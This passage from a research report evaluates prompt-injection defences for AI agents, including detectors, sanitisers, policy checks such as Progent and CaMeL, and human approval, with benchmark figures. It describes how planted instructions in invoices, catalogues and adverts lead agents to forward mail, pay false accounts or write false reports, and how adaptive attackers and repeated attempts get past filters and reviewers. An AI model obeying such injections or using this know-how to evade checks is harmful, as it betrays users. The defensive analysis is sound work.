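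CausalArmor also blanks out the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the flagged text, since that reasoning may already follow the attacker's plan. It then has the agent choose again. Averaged over several models and attacks, 0.29% of attacks succeeded when the reasoning was blanked out, compared with 1.75% when it was left in.

The researchers also tested it on DoomArena, using a simulated shop where the attacker reads the customer's conversation with the agent and plants instructions tailored to that conversation in the product catalogue. The agent used Gemini 3 Pro.

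| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Time, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 73.6% | 1.00 |
| Repeating the user's request | 72.7% | 65.0% | 1.06 |
| PiGuard, a trained detector | 5.6% | 55.1% | 1.16 |
| CausalArmor | 3.7% | 71.0% | 1.38 |

CausalArmor's advantage over PiGuard is mostly in utility. It reduced task completion by under 3 percentage points, compared with 18 for PiGuard. But it was slower than PiGuard, and runs took 38% longer even without an attack. If an attacker made it flag most steps, the delay would approach that of cleaning everything.

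Paying a genuine invoice could easily trigger a false alarm. The payment call contains an account number that appears only in the invoice. Without the invoice, a model would have to guess the number, and guessing eight random digits lowers the log probability by about 18 (8 × ln 10). The invoice may therefore seem to have more influence than the user, even though the user asked for the payment. In the 24 matched cases from Ahad and colleagues, legitimate tool results also pushed every score towards "attack". A false alarm isn't necessarily harmful, because the sanitiser still has to decide whether there is anything to remove, but it would delay a routine task.

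### Why detectors struggle with long documents

A detector gives each document a score and flags those above a threshold. Geng and colleagues tried three detectors on their long documents, using the standard attack:

| Detector | Clean documents flagged | Injected documents missed |
|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 100% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker | 100% | 0% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 50–99%, depending on the task |

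DataSentinel, Attention Tracker and PromptGuard would be no use for screening long reports. DataSentinel and Attention Tracker catch every injection only because they flag every document. PromptGuard almost never flags a clean document, but it misses most attacks.

Attention Tracker relies on an observation similar to PISanitizer's, that successful injections draw the model's attention. It might have failed because its threshold was far too low for texts of this length, even if injected documents still scored higher than clean ones. Researchers often measure this ranking with AUC, the probability that a random injected document scores higher than a random clean one. A detector can have a perfect AUC of 1.00 on one collection and still flag everything, or nothing, when a user applies the same threshold to another. Anyone buying a detector therefore needs to know its error rates at a fixed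 threshold on documents like their own.

Adding a step that locates the injection doesn't make up for a poor detector. Geng and colleagues paired each detector with AttnTrace, a method for tracing which text led to an answer, and deleted the text it identified in flagged documents. DataSentinel flagged every clean HotpotQA document, so useful text was deleted from all of them and the score fell from 0.59 to 0.40. With PromptGuard, 56% of attacks still succeeded.

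### When most alarms are false

The detector in the example of the 10,000 emails raised about 100 false alarms for 9 real ones. A better detector that caught 95% of injections would have much the same trouble. With 1 injected document in 1,000 and 1% of clean documents wrongly flagged, 100,000 documents would produce 95 real alarms and 999 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 999) = 8.7%

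Whoever reviews the alarms will soon expect the next one to be false too.

If the detector caught all 100 injections, the share of alarms that were real would rise only to 9.1%. Reducing false alarms would help much more, but the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% before even half the alarms were real. To demonstrate a rate that low, a tester would need about 3,000 clean documents without a single false alarm, by the rule of dividing 3 by the number of trials. The LongBench tests used 600, so even PromptGuard's perfect record there only shows that its false alarm rate is probably below 0.5%.

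False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because they read so much. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of clean documents, an agent that opens 50 of them during a task has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. If every alarm stops the task, more than a third of such tasks will fail even without an attacker.

A sanitiser has the advantage that nobody needs to review its alarms, but its false alarms delete legitimate text, and the user may not notice. PISanitizer removed an average of only 0.81 tokens from each clean LongBench document. If it usually deletes about 20 tokens at a time, that could still mean about 4% of clean documents lost a phrase. The harm depends on which phrase is lost, and some documents, such as invoices, contain several important ones.

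### General safety filters on INFUSE

Some companies already run a safety classifier on their chatbots. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether such classifiers also protect agents that work through a computer's command line. Their benchmark has 40 tasks, such as fixing a program or setting up a server, and 56 attacks hidden in files, program output and other things the agent reads. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average across 19 models.

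For the defence tests, they chose 20 of the attacks and up to 10 tasks on which agents had proved most vulnerable. They used five models, so the starting rate was much higher:

| Defence | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard | 44.0% |
| Qwen Guard | 43.8% |
| Paraphrasing what the agent reads | 41.9% |
| Marking where outside text begins and ends | 25.7% |
| Telling the agent to ignore injected instructions | 14.3% |

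Llama Guard and Qwen Guard are built to classify unsafe chat, not to find or remove injections. An instruction to change a version number in a file may be an attack, but it contains nothing offensive for such a classifier to detect. The result is a good reason not to rely on a chat filter to find or remove injections. The benchmark didn't include PISanitizer or SONAR, so the result doesn't show how well they work.

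Paraphrasing again turned out to be unreliable. It made attacks more successful against two of the five models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 14B.

It's odd that a plain instruction in the prompt did best, because similar instructions did almost nothing in the LongBench tests, where 72.8% of standard attacks still succeeded, compared with 74.3% with no defence. The models, attacks and wording all differed, so I'd be wary of generalising from either result. On INFUSE, the instruction also lowered one model's task score by 16.9 percentage points and raised another's by 42.4.

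The INFUSE figures probably undercount successful attacks. A language model judged each run. Three people checked a sample and agreed that the agent had complied in 60 runs, of which the model had missed 24. The sample deliberately included many hard cases, so the error rate over the whole benchmark should be lower.

### What a filter does to the invoice

A command to forward the user's mail is the easiest case for a filter because it tells the model to act, is unrelated to the invoice, and has no surrounding text that depends on it. PISanitizer would probably delete it, and it would also be a good candidate for removal by SONAR.

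PISanitizer can also remove legitimate instructions, such as those in a genuine invoice. When Geng and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, it cut the attack success rate from 48% to 3%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 82% to 71%. They examined 13 cases in which the filter did harm. In 11 of them, it deleted a legitimate instruction that the task needed, including a request to pay a bill by bank transfer to a particular account.

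SONAR would probably make the same mistake, since it marks sentences that read as commands. Datta and colleagues didn't test it on agents with tools, so nobody knows how often this would happen. SONAR also tends to delete a sentence from clean text, which is risky in a document as short as an invoice, where that sentence might contain the due date.

These filters remove instructions, so they don't catch a false account number that comes without one. Geng and colleagues state that PISanitizer can't defend against this kind of false information. In a test where the attacker injected both an instruction and data, PISanitizer removed the instruction and attack success fell from 75% to zero. But the leftover data still hurt the model's performance, and its score recovered only to 0.67, below the original 0.76.

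The remark about urgency is a borderline case. A filter may treat a supplier's request to pay at once as an instruction and delete it. But a statement that the payment is overdue contains no instruction, and the user would want to know about it.

Geng and colleagues suggest using PISanitizer to flag instructions instead of always deleting them. The assistant could then ask the user to confirm the payment, or a policy could check the account. If the supplier's account number came from the company's own records, as in the stricter versions of FIDES and CaMeL, deleting the number on the invoice would hardly matter. Filtered text should keep its untrusted label, because a document with no instructions can still be false.

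## What happens when attackers adapt and defences are compared side by side

In the PISanitizer tests, a program tuned the wording of the "optimised" attacks to the model, not to the filter. An attacker who knew about the filter would try to get past both. Most of the success rates in published work on defences come from attackers who did not try to get past the defence.

### Why a fixed set of attacks misleads

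Researchers often test new defences with published attacks. Those attacks worked on older models, but developers have since had time to train newer models to ignore them. A low attack success rate may therefore reflect the model's training more than the strength of the defence. Li and colleagues think such training has probably happened with AgentDojo's standard attack, so they based their main comparison of defences on older models.

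Researchers in other areas of computer security assume that the attacker knows the design of the defence and has plenty of time and computing power. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) made the same assumption in *The Attacker Moves Second* and got past most of the twelve published defences they tested more than 90% of the time. The papers that introduced those defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

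The twelve defences relied on prompts, retrained models or detectors, and some were meant to stop users from extracting harmful content, not injections. Narisetty and colleagues call such defences in-band, because they depend on a model recognising an attack in the text it reads. FIDES and CaMeL are out-of-band, because ordinary code makes the final decision about each tool call. There is therefore no reason to assume they would fail in the same way. But their low attack success rates mostly come from the same kind of static test that made the in-band defences look strong.

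An adaptive test can prove that a defence fails but not that it works, because an unsuccessful attack may only mean that the attacker didn't try hard enough. Li and colleagues wrote some adaptive attacks by hand and tried them on three newer models with no added defence. Compared with the standard attack, the success rate rose from 0.4% to 2.1% on GPT-5 mini, from 5.0% to 5.6% on GPT-5.1 and from 0.9% to 3.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They conclude that research on attacks has fallen behind research on defences. That may be right, but a few handwritten attacks are a much easier test than a long search for attacks that work.

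### What repeated attempts do to a low success rate

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

In 2025, the security company Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with attacks it had selected for their strength. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, 4.7% succeeded on a single attempt, 33.6% within 10 attempts and 63.0% within 100. With p at 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for 10 attempts, which is fairly close, and 99% for 100, which is much too high.

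The likely reason is that 4.7% is an average over very different scenarios. An injection may succeed quite often in some, so that a persistent attacker soon gets through, and almost never in others, where further attempts make little difference. The success rate therefore rises slowly once the attacker has broken the easy scenarios.

A simple model fits the figures well. Suppose that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The model gives 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0%, which almost matches the published results. It also implies that the attacker gains nothing by continuing after 100 attempts. But a slightly different model fits just as well and has a different implication:

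| Attempts | Reported | All attempts independent | 63% of scenarios at 7.5%, the rest immune | 60% of scenarios at 7.8%, the rest at 0.08% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34.1% | 33.7% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63.0% | 63.1% |
| 1,000 | not reported | 100% | 63.0% | 82.0% |

The three published figures are not enough to tell the last two columns apart. So although the attacks on 37% of the test scenarios failed 100 times, a company can't assume that 37% of its own tasks are safe.

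The gap also doesn't help a company if an attacker sends one invoice to each of 1,000 customers instead of 1,000 invoices to one customer. At 4.7% per attempt, the attacker can expect about 47 successes, whether or not the attempts are independent.

Anthropic describes the test in its system card, or safety report, for Opus 4.5. Gray Swan picked the attacks that had worked on several leading models in a competition with thousands of participants. The card charts results for indirect injection alone and for indirect injection combined with direct injection and attempts to extract harmful content, so the three figures may not describe hidden instructions alone. Narisetty and colleagues attribute the figures to a test of coding agents with an adaptive attack tool called Shade. This seems mistaken, because Anthropic's figures for Shade on coding tasks are far lower, at 0.3% for one attempt and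 10.0% for 200 attempts when the model could reason at length before acting.

### Figures from newer system cards

Anthropic also used Shade to attack models that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Opus 4.5 resisted every attack when it could reason at length ("extended thinking"). With standard thinking, the attack success rate was 0.71% on one attempt and 28.6% within 200 attempts. Additional safeguards roughly halved both figures, to 0.32% and 14.3%.

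Its successor, Opus 4.6, did much worse in such an environment. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards, even with extended thinking. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. Anthropic had written in the Opus 4.5 card that it would develop stronger attacks for computer use, so the increase may be due more to the test than to the model.

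These computer-use tests probably used only 14 scenarios, since all the 200-attempt figures are multiples of one fourteenth. If so, the perfect score for Opus 4.5 is still compatible with attackers succeeding in up to 19% of similar scenarios. For the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attackers' 200-attempt success rate was higher with safeguards (92.9%) than without them (85.7%), which would be a difference of one scenario.

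By mid-2026, the figures were much lower. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results of a newer benchmark of indirect injection:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
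| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rates were 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. These aren't comparable with the 4.7% for Opus 4.5, which came from an older benchmark. According to TechFeed, that benchmark was replaced because Claude models had come close to a perfect score on it. Anthropic developed the new one with Gray Swan and with British and American government institutes. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they work widely. The test is demanding, but its set of attacks is fixed, so the 2.0% doesn't estimate what an attacker could do by studying Opus 5 in particular.

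In one of its adaptive tests of browser agents, Anthropic gave an attacker 100 attempts in each environment and counted successes as a share of the injections the model encountered. The success rate against Opus 4.5 was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes in 129 scenarios. Dividing 3 by 129 gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the share of similar scenarios in which the same attacker would succeed. This is progress, though it applies to Anthropic's own software and attacker.

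OpenAI's figures show how much the choice of test matters. In August 2026 the company updated its card for GPT-5.6, a family of three models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that Sol, the most capable of the three, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. The average success rate for indirect attacks was 3.77%, about 75 times as high.

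The two smaller models, Terra and Luna, did slightly better than Sol on OpenAI's indirect tests, at 3.32% and 2.94%, but worse than Sol on the benchmark in Anthropic's card. A buyer looking for the safest of the three would choose a different model depending on which company's results they used.

### Progent under one adaptive attack

Researchers have run a small adaptive test on Progent, a rule-based policy check. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules for which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. Ordinary code then checks every call against those rules. Because Progent needs access only to the calls, a developer can add it to an existing agent, whereas CaMeL would require rebuilding the agent.

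The rules can also change during a run. If a tool's result shows that the agent needs another tool, the rule-writing model can allow it. This makes Progent more flexible than a fixed plan, but it lets a model that has read untrusted text influence the rules. Progent's developers reported that their own adaptive attacks on this part of the system succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time with GPT-4o.

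Narisetty and colleagues repeated the exercise with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that served as both the agent and the rule-writer. They used the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings and ran everything three times. They tested two attacks, AgentDojo's standard template and a template of their own aimed at the rule-writer. The table shows average attack success.

| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
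|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut attack success to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better overall than the standard one. In the workspace setting, the small model ignored the injections even without a defence, typically because the user had asked only for a summary and the model wrote one. Attack success there was zero, which lowers all three averages. In banking and Slack alone, attack success averaged 38.7% without a defence, 6.4% with Progent under the standard attack, and 4.0% with Progent under the adaptive attack.

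Oddly, the adaptive attack did worse than one written without any knowledge of Progent. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the wording meant to reassure the rule-writer also made the injection less persuasive to the agent. The 2.6% may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The results barely varied between runs, but that shows only that they are repeatable on the same 24 tasks with the same template.

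They also didn't test attacks that stay within the agent's permissions. If the user asks the assistant to pay an invoice, Progent's rules have to allow a payment. Progent checks the tool's name and arguments but not where the arguments came from, so it could refuse a false account number only if the rule-writer already knew the right one.

Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under the standard attack, from 45.2% to 27.1%. Banking was unaffected, but the rate fell by more than half in Slack. Each task also needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. A developer can set Progent so that updates only tighten the rules. That would remove the route the adaptive attack targeted, but would presumably stop more legitimate tasks too.

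### Ten defences on open-ended tasks

AgentDyn, the benchmark of tasks that can't be fully planned in advance, also requires the agent to follow helpful instructions from outside. For example, the bank may answer a request for a large payment by emailing the user a one-time code, which the agent has to find and enter.

The tasks are also longer than AgentDojo's, averaging 7.1 steps instead of 3.5, and the agent has about 33 tools instead of 20. Li and colleagues put injections only where an outsider could plausibly write, such as in an advertisement on a web page. They ran 560 attack cases with AgentDojo's standard attack. All rows in the table use GPT-4o except the last, because Meta SecAlign is a model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers retrained to resist injections.

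| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Repeating the user's request | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Marking outside text | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| ProtectAI (detector) | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 (detector) | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Tool filtering | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
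| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

Most of the defences with low attack success also stopped the agent from working. ProtectAI and PIGuard mistook the helpful instructions for injections. CaMeL completed nothing with any of the 12 models, so its perfect security score has no practical value on these tasks. Progent's rules became less accurate as the number of tools grew, and the mistakes built up until it blocked almost everything the agent needed. Progent did complete 25% of tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the choice of model mattered.

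PromptGuard 2 worked well when there was no attack, but when it detected an injection it discarded the whole tool result, including the information the agent needed. Task completion fell to 20.8%, and more than a quarter of the attacks still succeeded.

DRIFT and Meta SecAlign have the best balance of security and utility. Li is also the lead author of DRIFT, so an independent test would be welcome, although he is the lead author of PIGuard too, which did badly.

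Meta SecAlign's result needs more caution. Its attack success rate was 9.0%, compared with 1.9% on AgentDojo, so changing the tasks weakened it considerably even though the style of attack was the same. Nasr and colleagues also included it among the twelve defences they tested, and Narisetty and colleagues cite a 96% success rate for adaptive attacks on it. The most practical defence in a static comparison can therefore still fail against an adaptive attacker.

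AgentDyn left out user confirmation, a protection that several of these systems rely on. The agents often stopped to ask for it, which ends the task in an automated test, so Li and colleagues told them to complete everything without asking. Some of the stricter defences might have completed more tasks if a person had been available to approve unusual steps, but AgentDyn did not measure how much security that person would add.

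### One oracle for every kind of defence

Developers test their defences with different models, tasks and definitions of success, so their results are hard to compare. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) introduces one test for prompts, detectors, policy checks, taint tracking and human approval. The test has 13 tasks and 12 simulated tools, including some that send email, run commands or change the settings of industrial equipment.

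The oracle compares what the agent did with what the user's request authorised. It doesn't use the defence's decision, so a defence can't improve its score by labelling a harmful action as safe. Aljumaily and colleagues also rated each action's severity from 0 to 10. A plain success rate would treat writing a file (severity 3) and changing an equipment setting (severity 9) as equal.

They tested four policy checks, each stricter than the last:

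- a list of the tools the agent may use
- simple checks on the arguments of each call
- hardened versions of those argument checks
- permissions tied to the task, with a rule against sending information out after the agent has read something confidential

Under the strictest check, an assistant asked to pay one supplier would have permission to pay that supplier and nobody else.

### Fuzzing the policy checks

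A policy check can have bugs, like any other code. Programs often accept several ways of writing the same address, file name or number. If a check compares the text of an argument with a list of forbidden values, it may miss a forbidden value written in a format that isn't on the list, even though the tool will interpret the value correctly and act on it.

Aljumaily and colleagues fuzzed the checks by generating variants of harmful calls. They kept 33 that really had the harmful effect and counted how many each check would admit:

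| Policy check | Harmful variants admitted, of 33 |
|---|---|
| List of allowed tools | 27 |
| Simple argument checks | 18 |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 |
| Permissions tied to the task | 1 |

This measures real code and needs no assumptions about how a language model behaves. Repeating it takes little compute because no model has to run. The usual remedy is to convert every argument to one standard form before checking it, as the oracle does.

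The strictest check has an unfair advantage in this comparison. Its permissions are the same as the list of authorised actions that the oracle uses, so the two agree almost by definition, as Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge. In a real company, somebody would have to work out what each request authorises, and any mistake would leave a gap in the check. The difference between 18 and 6 is therefore more informative than the 1, because it comes from better programming of the same kind of check.

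A static test would miss that difference. In the runs with real language models, which didn't vary the format of their calls, attacks succeeded about equally often against the simple and the hardened checks. In the simulation, the attacker tried different formats, and after up to 25 attempts it had succeeded in 85% of campaigns against the simple checks and 31% against the hardened ones.

### Results with two real models

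Aljumaily and colleagues ran the same tasks with two open Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They tested each combination of model and defence against 156 attacks. The table separates attacks in which the model proposed the attacker's call from those in which the call went through and achieved the goal.

| Defence | 1.5B proposed | 1.5B succeeded | 7B proposed | 7B succeeded |
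|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Warning, with outside text marked | 47% | 42% | 42% | 40% |
| Outside text marked, plus a detector | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| List of allowed tools | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | 67% | 10% | 81% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
| Permissions tied to the task | 64% | 1.3% | 84% | 7.7% |
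| Task permissions, marking and detector | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The policy checks stop most of the model's bad calls but don't make it less likely to propose them. The other defences work by reducing that likelihood, and their effect varied a lot between the two models. A warning in the prompt had no measurable effect on the smaller model but cut the larger one's rate of proposing bad calls from 86% to 55%.

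All the attacks that got past the strictest check were on one task, in which the agent had to write a status report about a pressure reading. The injection made it write a false report. Writing the report was the agent's job, so the call was within its permissions, as in the example of the false account number.

Each of the 13 tasks was attacked 12 times, for 156 attacks in total. The larger model's 7.7% attack success rate means that it wrote the false report all 12 times and no other attack succeeded. Repetition would therefore gain an attacker almost nothing. If attempts were independent, a 7.7% rate would rise to 55% after ten, but attacks on the other 12 tasks failed every time. Aljumaily and colleagues calculated the ten-attempt rate task by task and got 8%.

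The strictest check had little effect on the larger model's ordinary work. The model completed 99% of clean tasks, those with no attacker involved, with or without it. The smaller model's completion rate rose from 50% to 71% with the check, which blocked the unauthorised calls it had been making in 40% of clean runs. Only the smaller model benefited in this way, and few companies would trust it with payments.

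The detector did better than the simulation had assumed. Aljumaily and colleagues had assumed in the simulation that every defence based on prompts or detectors would weaken as the attacker kept trying, and the attack success rate against all of them reached 100%. Results from the real models were roughly consistent with this for the warning alone, with calculated success rates over ten attempts of 91% and 85%. With marking and a detector, the rate was 38% for the smaller model and 0% for the larger one. The larger model's result clearly contradicts the assumed decline, and the smaller model's result gives it little support.

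The simulation ranked attacks on a single scale of strength, with stronger ones more likely to work, but this assumption also failed. On the smaller model without a guardrail, the measured success rates for six levels were 4%, 21%, 50%, 4%, 0% and 4%. The levels turned out to be different kinds of attack, and the model was vulnerable mainly to one of them.

The zero for the larger model doesn't show that its detector would withstand an adaptive attacker, because these attacks came from fixed families and none was designed with the detector in mind. The detectors among the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested also looked good until someone attacked them directly.

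### Human approval and taint in the simulation

Aljumaily and colleagues' results for human approval and taint tracking come from a simulation with assumed failure rates. They didn't test these defences with either real model, and no real person reviewed anything.

In the simulation, the reviewer at first catches 90% of harmful requests. Two things wear this down. One is fatigue from approving ordinary requests, and the other is an attacker who keeps sending more. The chance of catching a harmful request is

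h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93^k

where L is the average number of approval requests in an ordinary task and k is the number of earlier attempts and requests. If L is 0.57, the reviewer catches about 75% of harmful requests at the start and only 36% after ten earlier ones. The numbers are guesses, but the direction is plausible.

The table shows what happened when the simulated model obeyed the attacker every time. A severe action is one rated 8 or higher.

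| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Runs with a severe action | Average harm, 0 to 10 | Requests per ordinary task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task permissions alone | 23% | 0% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Task permissions, approval of severe actions | 23% | 0% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Task permissions, approval triggered by severity or taint | 9% | 0% | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Hardened checks, same approval rule | 35% | 2% | 1.70 | 0.56 |
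| List of allowed tools, same approval rule | 75% | 54% | 5.92 | 0.57 |
| Approval rule with no policy check | 100% | 100% | 10.00 | 0.60 |

Asking a person to approve severe actions added nothing to the strictest check, which had already blocked all the harmful ones. Taint tracking helped by also requiring approval for milder actions, such as writing a report, once the agent had read untrusted content. The only remaining attacks used these milder actions, so the extra approvals cut the remaining harm by 62%, from 0.69 to 0.26. However, more than half of ordinary tasks then triggered an approval request, nearly twice as many as before.

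Some of those requests were unnecessary. When Aljumaily and colleagues stopped asking about severe actions that involved no untrusted data, requests fell by a third and harm didn't increase. This works only behind a strong policy check. With the hardened argument checks instead, skipping these requests made the system depend on taint tracking, and if the tracking failed completely, the rate of severe actions rose from 1.7% to 7.7%.

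Approval with no policy check behind it failed every time. Repeated attempts can also get past human reviewers. A reviewer who never tires but misses 10% of harmful requests has a 93% chance of letting through at least one of 25. One remedy is for the system to automatically refuse all requests after the first one or two in a run. With a limit of one, the rate of severe actions fell from 100% to 17% even without a policy check, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by about four percentage points.

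The simulated reviewer can recognise harmful actions but overlooks some of them. A real reviewer often couldn't recognise a false account number, so the 62% is probably too optimistic for payments.

In the simulation, missing rules increased harm more than reviewer fatigue did. With only 80% of the strictest check's rules, average harm rose from 0.69 to 1.62, and approval and taint tracking reduced it to 0.80. With 60% of the rules, average harm was 3.21 without approval and 2.17 with it.
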